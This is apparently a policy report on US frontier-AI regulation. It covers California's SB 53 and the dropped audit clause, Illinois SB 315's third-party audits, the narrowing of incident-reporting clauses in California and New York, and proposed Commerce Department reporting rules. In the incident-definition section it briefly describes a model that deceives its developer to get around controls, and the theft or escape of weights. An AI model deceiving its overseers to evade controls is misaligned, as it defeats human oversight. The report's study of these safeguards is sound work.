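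Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September but wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His veto message did not mention audits. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to the most basic uses of a large system.

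In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a law that covers the wrong models can be too strict with some and miss others. But they were reasons to change which models the bill covered, and an audit clause could have been kept.

The associations also made one of the governor's points. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote that small companies could build risky models, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Newsom may have got the argument from them, but academics and start-ups also argued against the bill. It hardly matters for the audit clause which of them persuaded him, because the clause failed along with the rest of a much larger bill, for reasons unrelated to auditing.

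### SB 53: an audit clause added in July and gone by September

After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party assessments. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly audits to Wiener's new bill, SB 53, citing the group's advice. The committee delayed the first audits until 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. No member voted against the amended bill. The committee had accepted the need for audits specifically, whereas Newsom, when he vetoed SB 1047, had accepted only a general need for safety rules.

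The audit clause lasted about seven weeks. The Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward, released SB 53 with amendments on 29 August. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, records changes to the text on 2 and 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the text as of 5 September, lists the removal of the audits first among recent amendments. Other amendments on the list cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

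Nobody has publicly explained why the audits were dropped. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given technical help. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they could not answer questions about who had edited what. San Francisco Public Press later asked for records of contacts with industry, but officials in the legislature declined to release them.

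The associations' known letters do not settle the matter. They wrote to Wiener on 12 July, four days before the committee took up the audit clause. After the clause was dropped, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote that they appreciated "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks" and set out their remaining complaints, including the size of the fines, the risk to trade secrets and the new whistleblower rules. The passages quoted in the legislature's analysis do not mention audits.

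AB 1405, another bill before the legislature in 2025, would have set up a state register of AI auditors. According to a California Legislature analysis, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, a technology group, called the bill premature because it imposed mandatory audits before there were comprehensive standards or qualified auditors. The coalition very probably thought the same of the audit clause in SB 53.

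So industry probably helped to remove the clause, but the public record does not prove it. The governor's office took part in the same talks, and it could insist on its own changes because the governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill. But the usual reasons for dropping such a clause do not explain its removal well. Cost was not pressing, because no developer would have paid for an audit before 2030. The committee had picked that year because auditors were scarce, so anyone still worried about the shortage could have asked for a later date.

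The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, publish a report on the risks of each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, though the legislature narrowed this duty in the same weeks. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any.

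Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. It spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to state records cited by San Francisco Public Press. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the law would require what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competition from pushing them to do less. It also said the bill applied the principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure. But without an audit, the state will usually learn that a company has broken its own framework only if the company admits it, an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

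### Illinois: an earlier start and different allies

The bill Illinois took up in spring 2026 copied most of SB 53 and added an audit requirement. That requirement was not just a milder version of the one California had dropped.

| | SB 53 in August 2025 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 2028 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety protocol | Whether it follows its own framework and the law's disclosure rules |
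| Who sees the result | The attorney general receives a summary | The public sees a summary and a redacted report |
| Highest fine for a developer | $10 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Fine for an auditor | Up to $10,000 per violation | None |

Illinois set lower fines and exempted more companies, but its audits start two years earlier and the public will see much more of the results. A company that opposed the California clause on principle would have had little reason to welcome the Illinois one.

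The associations opposed the Illinois audit requirement. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 American companies, wrote to the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, two days later. NetChoice, which campaigns against internet regulation, testified in the House on 26 May. After the legislature passed the bill, NetChoice and CCIA each asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it. NetChoice also suggested that he could instead strike out the audit clause and keep the rest.

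Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July with the audit clause intact. The House had passed it unanimously, and five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Dougherty reports that New York already required one audit when a company first qualified under its law, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no comparable requirement in New York or California.

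The clearest difference from California was that the developers had split from the trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 while it was in the legislature. According to the commentary *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a national direction if their laws were aligned. OpenAI may have accepted the audit in exchange for similar laws in all three states. Both companies also had a competitive reason to support it, since a developer that already pays for safety work gains if its rivals must prove they do it too.

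Their support made it harder to argue that nobody could comply. San Francisco Public Press had named only five companies that California's thresholds covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Illinois uses the same thresholds, so two of the companies most likely to have to buy audits supported the requirement. NetChoice's letters, by contrast, carry a note that its views are not necessarily those of its members.

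Illinois also had less to lose than California. Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. Bos, NetChoice's head of government affairs, warned in her letter to Pritzker, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that investors and researchers would avoid Illinois. But a developer could not escape the law by moving its laboratory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the most advanced models are used nationwide, so the three states' laws together amount to a national standard.

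Recent events may have helped too. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, spoke of a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. Pritzker had already signed the law when the incidents at AI laboratories became public later in July, so they cannot explain it.

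### The shortage of auditors and standards

All four associations made roughly the same case against the audit, and they largely had the facts right. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) says AI auditors had no widely recognised certification standards, no licences and no body to supervise them. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. Bos pointed out that nobody had written any for the safety of frontier models. She said companies would have to hire auditors who did not exist or risk fines of up to $3 million.

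The objection is weaker against this audit than against audits in general. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, mostly through documents and interviews. This is much easier than certifying that a model is safe, which would be very hard because experts disagree about how to test for safety. The auditor still has to make some judgements, for example over which deviations are "material", but financial auditors make similar ones.

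In her May testimony, Bos also argued that no auditor could assess terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "child safety risk". Neither term appears in the Senate text filed a week before she testified, and she left the argument out of her letter to the governor.

The number of audits will also be small. If the law covers about five companies at first, Illinois needs only enough qualified people for about five audits a year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build up the expertise. A fixed date also gives auditing firms a reason to hire and train people, which they would lack if the work might never come.

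But in such a small market, an auditor with only one or two large clients cannot easily afford to lose one. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. CCIA was therefore right to ask who would license auditors and hold them to account, and SB 315 does not provide for either.

CCIA wanted Illinois to study these questions first, as Virginia had decided to do. Virginia's law requires a state department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent verifiers. The answers would be useful, but CCIA proposed no date for audits to begin after the study, and Bos told the House that audits should begin only after the necessary foundations were in place. Illinois could have ordered a study and kept the 2028 date. Instead, its law requires the emergency management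 agency to publish an annual report from 2029 that includes any changes to the law it recommends, so the state can use the first audits to work out what a proper standard should contain.

### New rules for auditors and a voluntary accord

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have registered auditors with the state and set minimum standards for their competence, transparency and ethics. These provisions are close to what CCIA said Illinois lacked, but the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at the time. A register makes it easier to find a suitable auditor but does not require developers to hire one.

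On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to use outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it would probably not qualify. Unless Congress or a court overrides the Illinois law, the companies it covers will have to hire an auditor from 2028.

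## Early warning of incidents: one clause changed in California and New York

An auditor examines a developer once a year at most, so officials need another way to learn of an accident while they can still act. SB 53 in California and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in New York both require developers to report serious incidents to the state. In the summer of 2025, both bills could require developers to report the theft of a dangerous model before anyone had been hurt. California's legislators narrowed their clause that September, and New York's copied the change the following year. Under both laws, a developer must now report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

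### What an early report is for

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model without the developer's permission. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model would probably keep some of its safeguards at first, but that someone with full control of it could "train those away". The developer could not switch off the copy or see how people were using it.

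A prompt report gives other people time to prepare. State officials could alert the police and federal agencies, and other developers could check whether the same intruders had entered their systems. If the model was good at biology, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. If officials first hear of the theft after an attack, the report may help them find out what happened, but it comes too late for these precautions.

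Officials in both states accepted this reasoning. When California's privacy committee took up SB 53 in July 2025, its staff quoted the governor's expert group, which had noted that governments in other fields collect reports of "near misses" as well as accidents. Reporting was meant to let people deal with potential harms before they became catastrophes, and the California Legislature repeated that aim in its September analysis, after the clause had changed. New York's legislators wrote in the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, that "timely reporting of critical safety incidents to the government is essential".

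### Four versions of the clause

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March, and the developer finds out on 10 March. On 1 September, someone uses the copy in an attack that injures several people, and the developer learns of the connection the same day. The last row of the table gives the developer's legal deadline for reporting.

| | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
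|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Theft of weights | Always counts | Counts if it causes death or injury | Counts if it is evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Counts if it causes death or injury |
| First crossing of the developer's own danger threshold | Counts | Does not count | Not listed | Does not count |
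| Time allowed | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Latest report in the example | 25 March | 16 September | 13 March | 4 September |

In July 2025, the list of critical safety incidents in SB 53 began with "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a foundation model, according to the California Legislature. On 5 September, legislators added seven words, "that results in death or bodily injury". They also narrowed the item on loss of control. Such an event had been reportable if it damaged property, but now it had to cause death or injury. They also removed an item, added by the privacy committee in July, that required a report when a model first reached a danger threshold set by its developer.

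New York's bill used the broader term "safety incident". According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant a known case of critical harm, or one of four other events if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four events were a model acting on its own without a user's request, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use of a model, and "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

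San Francisco Public Press describes the duty to report theft in this version as unconditional, which slightly overstates it. A company would not have had to report a theft that did not raise the risk of critical harm. The theft provision in California's July text was broader.

The 2026 amendment replaced "safety incident" with "critical safety incident" and adopted California's list, including the condition on stolen weights. One item on that list can still produce an early warning, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

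Both laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule does not help with stolen weights, because a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. Even then, the developer has to connect the harm to its model, which may be difficult if the thieves ran their copy on their own computers.

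The sponsors of the RAISE Act presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory over California's 15 days. In the example, the shorter deadline brings the report forward by 12 days, from 16 to 4 September. The narrower definition, however, delays New York's report by 175 days.

### What the broader duty would have cost

The original RAISE Act would have required few companies to report. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, according to *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), a press release from the bill's Senate sponsor. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* names the same five companies that SB 53 covers. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) adds the Chinese company DeepSeek.

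The report was also short. New York's original bill required the date, the reasons the event qualified, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. MultiState compares the timetable and procedure with those for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which large technology companies already have staff to handle.

The California committee did not estimate how many reports the state would receive, and the opponents complained about the burden without giving a number. If a company filed one report a month, and each took 80 hours of specialists' time at $200 an hour (all invented figures), each report would cost $16,000 and the company would spend $192,000 a year. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that is about 0.04 per cent. The cost would have to be about 26 times higher to reach 1 per cent of revenue. Most of those hours would be spent finding out what had happened, which a company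 that had lost a valuable model would want to do anyway.

The state would receive 60 reports a year. If an official spent two days on each, the reports would take about half of one person's working year. California's Department of Justice had expected to need eight staff, but for all its duties under SB 53, not just these reports. In New York, the amended Act charges the running costs to the large developers, so taxpayers would pay little in either case.

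The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and universities, opposed the RAISE Act, arguing that it would create "a reporting and compliance bureaucracy" and distract developers from the safety work they were already doing. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* also reports the Alliance's claims that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products and that companies would probably stop offering advanced models in New York. The difficulty of foreseeing harm is a fair objection to the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It is a weaker objection to the incident clause, because a developer reports a theft after it has happened.

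The commercial cost, mainly lost customers and legal exposure, is harder to estimate. The amended New York law reduces it by exempting incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, and California has a similar exemption. The annual public summaries leave out the companies' names. But so few companies are covered that outsiders might still guess whose incident a summary described. New York's office can also pass a report to the attorney general.

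### Why California changed its clause

The committee analysis of 11 September is the best official evidence of why the California clause changed. The staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They listed several changes, including one that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". They also listed the removal of the audits, and their analysis is the closest thing to an official explanation for that change too.

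The analysis also lists nine organisations that opposed the bill outright or unless the legislature amended it. All nine were business associations, including TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association. Legislators who tried to satisfy the registered opposition were therefore satisfying industry.

It is less clear who asked for the condition about death or injury. In their September letter, as the committee quotes it, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to the deadline. They wrote that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. Both states let developers amend a report when they learn more, which addresses much of the concern about incomplete facts.

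Limiting reports to thefts that cause injury does not help a company that needs more time to investigate. Someone may have asked for this limit in the talks Wiener's office held over the bill. There is good evidence that industry opposition caused the narrowing, but it does not show which association or company was responsible for the wording.

### New York: passage, delay and signature

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act with Gounardes. Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the proposal to 5 March 2025. The Senate passed the bill on 12 June, and the Assembly passed it the same month. Legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favour, and polls found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported it. The AI Alliance wrote to lawmakers in June to express "deep concern" and called the bill "unworkable".

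The bill then needed the signature of Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat. A New York governor can wait until the end of the calendar year to sign or veto a bill, and can use that time to negotiate "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor agrees to sign the original bill, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Hochul has actively used this procedure as an alternative to the veto. The negotiations are private, so the public sees the exact terms only when the second bill appears.

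Both sides raised money for Hochul while she was deciding. On 3 October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in Manhattan that drew AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Julie Samuels and the investor Ron Conway. Samuels was the president of Tech:NYC, an industry group that had lobbied against the RAISE Act. Conway was a principal backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed the Act and later campaigned against Bores. San Francisco Public Press takes these accounts from the New York Times.

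Two groups also made the argument to the public. On 23 November the AI Alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The Alliance said in them that the Act would slow down a technology sector that supported 400,000 jobs in New York. Using Meta's advertising records, Field estimates that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel, New York University and Cornell. None of the universities Field contacted commented on whether they had known about the campaign.

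The American Innovators Network, supported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's decision. It also sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the Act would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. More than 150 parents wrote to the governor asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul initially proposed replacing the bill with text almost identical to SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, but the legislators considered it too weak to accept. MultiState says that she reportedly threatened to veto the Act if they refused. They eventually accepted most of California's text and won several additions, and Hochul signed the Act on 19 December. In her signing memo, she requested "certain clarifications" about the dangers that companies would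 have to report. In a press release the same day, the sponsors claimed "nation-leading protections" but did not mention the agreement to rewrite the Act.

Gounardes and Bores introduced the agreed changes in early January 2026. The amendment was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the Act it replaced. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and adopted the narrower definition of a reportable incident.

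### Whether the governor simply wanted matching laws

Hochul may have wanted New York's law to match California's, regardless of who had influenced California's version, so industry pressure is not the only possible explanation for the New York change. Gounardes confirmed that her office insisted on the California approach, and said of the negotiations, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that".

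There are good arguments for matching laws, and some come from outside industry. In the first hours after a break-in, a company's security staff should be stopping the intruders, and its lawyers should not have to apply a different definition of an incident in each state. A single definition also makes it easier to compare incidents across states. MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws in California and New York would better withstand federal preemption, so a governor who cared only about safety might give up a broader clause to protect both laws.

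But Hochul did not insist on a complete match. New York kept a shorter deadline, which also starts when a developer has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The state created a new office to enforce the law and set a higher maximum penalty than California for repeat violations. Developers in New York must also describe their safety plans "in detail". Having accepted these differences, Hochul could have accepted one more for stolen weights without losing much uniformity. Her request for clarifications in the signing memo suggests that she cared about this definition in particular.

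A company operating in both states could also have managed two definitions fairly easily, by using the broader one to decide what to investigate and sending New York any report that California did not require. Under the amended Act, New York's office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Legislators could have avoided duplicate reporting through a similar arrangement between states, without narrowing the list of incidents.

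The wish for matching laws also does not explain why the two states had to match on the narrower text. Only three months before New York's negotiations ended, California's legislators had changed their clause to satisfy the bill's opponents. By copying the changed clause, New York adopted the result of that opposition, even if nobody had lobbied Hochul about stolen weights. Companies that operate nationwide had a reason to make California's law the standard elsewhere. After the signing, Bores said that some in industry had tried to present SB 53 as the "ceiling" for AI safety rules.

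The advertising is weak evidence that industry changed Hochul's mind. The advertisements Field quotes are about jobs and do not mention the definition of an incident. The two groups' reported spending was only about half of what the supporters' fundraiser raised for Hochul. Gounardes said he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) during the negotiations. His account is first-hand, but he also had a reason to blame outside pressure for a deal he had accepted.

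The evidence therefore best supports Hochul's insistence on the California text as the immediate cause of the change in New York. Industry probably made that text more attractive to her, but the evidence that industry influenced the wording is stronger for California than for New York.

### The risk of too many trivial reports

Industry's best objection to the original clauses is that they could have produced many reports of trivial events. In California's July text, any unauthorised access to a covered developer's model weights counted as an incident, however old or weak the model was. An engineer who opened the wrong file could have triggered a report. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download and modify, so it was unclear what unauthorised access would mean for them.

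New York's list had similar problems. AI agents often take steps that no user has specifically requested, and someone who logs in to a model with a colleague's password is using it without authorisation. Requiring "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk would have excluded most such cases. But companies facing a fine of up to $10 million might have reported doubtful cases as a precaution, and a small office that received hundreds of these reports could overlook an important one.

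Legislators could have avoided trivial reports without waiting for someone to be hurt. They could have limited the reporting duty to the theft or unexplained copying of weights from the most capable models, or required a report only if a theft materially increased catastrophic risk. California's legislators added that kind of condition to the item on deceptive models in the same round of amendments that tied theft to death or injury. Wanting to avoid trivial reports explains why they narrowed the theft clause, but not why they treated a stolen model differently from a deceptive one.

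### The position from January 2027

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as IRMI confirms, and will require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the new office within 72 hours. This duty applies regardless of revenue, but the Act's penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

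New York will have some other sources of early information. As in California, large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Neither source requires a developer to tell the state promptly if someone steals its model.

Gounardes has said he will try to change the law again. The office must publish its first annual report by the beginning of 2028, with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the Act. The office will struggle to judge whether the definition is too narrow, because it may never hear about thefts that have not yet hurt anyone unless developers volunteer the information.

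## Reports to the US Commerce Department by model developers and cloud providers

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have given it information routinely, before any accident, whereas California and New York wanted developers to report after something had gone wrong. The first, proposed in January, would have required cloud computing providers, which rent out servers over the internet, to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The second, proposed in September, would have required developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report every quarter. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

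Both reporting requirements went through notice-and-comment rule-making, the usual procedure for a federal agency. The agency publishes a draft, takes written comments and must consider them before it decides. It also publishes an estimate of the burden on firms. Such estimates were largely missing from the arguments over audits and incident reports.

### Identifying the customers of cloud providers

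Foreign hackers often rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators arrive. Some rent through resellers abroad who may not know who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), gave these practices as the main reason for the rule. It also raised a newer concern, that hackers could rent enough computing power to train an AI model to help with their attacks.

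Under the proposal, an American provider would have had to:

1. collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and work out which customers were foreign;
2. verify the identity of the foreign ones, including anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer company, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used;
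3. make its foreign resellers do the same, and drop any that did not;
4. tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks;
5. certify every year that its procedures were up to date.

The department left the technical definition of such a model for later. A provider with a good anti-abuse programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

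### Quarterly reports from developers

The September proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days to carry out 10^26 operations at its theoretical top speed, and longer in practice.

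The company would send the department a short email each quarter. The department would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests, including whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop.

The department justified the reports on grounds of national defence. It argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them. It also wanted to prepare for hostile groups using similar models. In January 2024 it had already sent a compulsory survey to the companies it believed were developing such models. The quarterly reports would have kept that information up to date, and companies that had completed the survey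 would not have had to repeat their answers.

### The official estimates, firm by firm

The table shows the department's estimates for both proposals. The averages per firm are calculated from its totals. The last row applies the hourly costs the department used in January for a manager ($118) and a lawyer ($157) to the hours it estimated in September.

| | Customer identification (January) | Developer and cluster reports (September) |
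|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | 0 to 15 |
| Total burden per year | $276,633 to $171.7 million | 5,000 hours |
| Average per firm per year | About $11,000 to $93,000 | About 333 hours, if 15 firms report |
| The same hours in dollars | – | About $39,000 to $52,000 |

The September reports would cost companies little. They would take the average firm 333 hours a year, or about two weeks of one person's time per quarterly report. The department did not show how it arrived at 5,000 hours, and AI researchers cost more than the managers and lawyers in its January estimate. But even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, the average firm would spend $167,000 a year. The department described all the companies as well-resourced.

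The January estimate is much less useful, because the top of the range is more than 600 times the bottom. Most of the gap comes from the number of firms counted. The upper figure of $171.7 million includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, though the department conceded that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. That total is therefore almost certainly too high.

But the estimate per firm may be far too low for the largest providers. The department assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39. It also thought that four large companies dominated the market. If one of them opened 100,000 such accounts (a hypothetical figure), checking them by hand would cost $3.9 million a year. Automatic checks would cost less, but the estimate also left out the work of checking existing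 customers, whom the proposal covered.

The AI part of the January proposal was much cheaper than the rest. The department expected a report on a foreign customer's training run to take 20 minutes on average. A provider would also have to recognise such a run, which could be harder than filling in the report, but few customers train models that large. Most of the expense came from identifying ordinary customers to prevent ordinary hacking.

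Neither estimate included commercial costs, and the department did not put a dollar value on the January rule's benefits, saying it lacked the data.

### What commenters objected to, and what the department changed

The department had asked for comments on customer identification in September 2021 and received 21. The summary in its January proposal shows how far the objections went but does not name the commenters, so readers cannot tell from it which views came from trade associations.

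Few objections concerned the aim. Commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify their customers, although some thought that skilled hackers would get around the checks. ITIF, a technology think tank, took a similar position on the January proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It agreed that foreign attackers should not be able to exploit American cloud services but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective.

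Most of the other objections were about scope and cost. Some commenters wanted the rule to exclude providers that offered only finished software or programming tools, and those who mentioned foreign subsidiaries of American companies wanted them excluded too. Others asked for freedom to check risky customers more closely than safe ones, or for exemptions for firms with good security. Many worried about European and Californian privacy law. Some commenters, however, wanted the widest possible coverage and no exemptions.

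The department accepted several requests for a lighter rule. It excluded foreign subsidiaries, let firms design their own checks, created the exemption procedure and dropped the collection of national identity numbers, which it now considered unduly burdensome. But it kept free trials within the rule and refused to exempt small firms as a group, because attackers could use a small provider as easily as a large one. When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that it had incorporated many of the comments. The changes made the rule less burdensome but kept the part that would make it work, as a consultation should.

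The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts from countries or persons linked to repeated attacks. Some commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. This is a serious objection to account restrictions, which could affect many innocent customers in one country. It is weaker against the identity checks and barely applies to a report on a training run.

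For the September proposal, the department invited comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the information and where to set the thresholds. It could easily have met an objection to the frequency by requiring reports twice a year instead of four times. This would have saved each firm at most about 167 hours, though the government would have learned of some plans later.

Confidentiality was a more serious concern, because the answers would have described unreleased models and how companies protected them. The law already barred the department from publishing this information unless the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence. A leak or break-in was still possible, and the department called the information "extremely sensitive". Companies therefore had good reason to ask for strict security in storing the reports, but that concern did not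 require the department to abandon them.

### What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a general order on AI from October 2023, had called for the reports that the department proposed in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about three months after comments on the reports closed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, so the department had very little time to complete it before Trump revoked the order.

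The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but not necessarily the legal power to do so. The department had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to defence, and on an older order that passed this power to the department. The new administration could have continued the reports under its own name, so its failure to do so looks like a policy choice.

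The January proposal rested on two orders. Biden's order was the basis for the reports on training runs and the duties of foreign resellers. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel Trump's order, but in March 2025 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the proposal as not enacted.

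### How much of this to credit to lobbying

Apart from industry opposition, an obvious explanation for why the September rule never took effect is the revocation, which would have ended Biden's instruction even if every company had supported the reports. As in the California cases, officials had said that a low-cost measure was needed and had invited industry to comment. But the department published no revised text in which an association's request could appear. If associations asked only for fewer reports or better security, then because of the election they got far more than they had requested.

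Companies may have encouraged Trump to revoke the order. That would be influence over his whole AI policy, and showing it would take evidence about his campaign and advisers, not just a letter objecting to quarterly reports.

Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for the delay to the January rule, because opposition from cloud providers could have slowed the department during the almost nine months between the end of the comment period and the change of president. But the department had already taken 28 months to turn the 21 earlier comments into a proposal, so nine months without a final rule was not unusual. Both orders had also told it only to propose regulations on customer identification, which it had done by January 2024. The available evidence does not show how much of the delay came from industry pressure and how much from slow administration.

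Delay can still help an industry when an election is near, because the next administration can leave a draft rule unfinished. An association that holds up a rule for a few months may then never have to persuade anyone to abandon it. There is no evidence that anyone planned this here, and finishing the rule sooner would not have guaranteed its survival. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered worldwide chip exports, five days before it left office, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The comparison is imperfect because the Diffusion Rule limited sales, which gave chip makers a much stronger reason to oppose it than to oppose a quarterly report.

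### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

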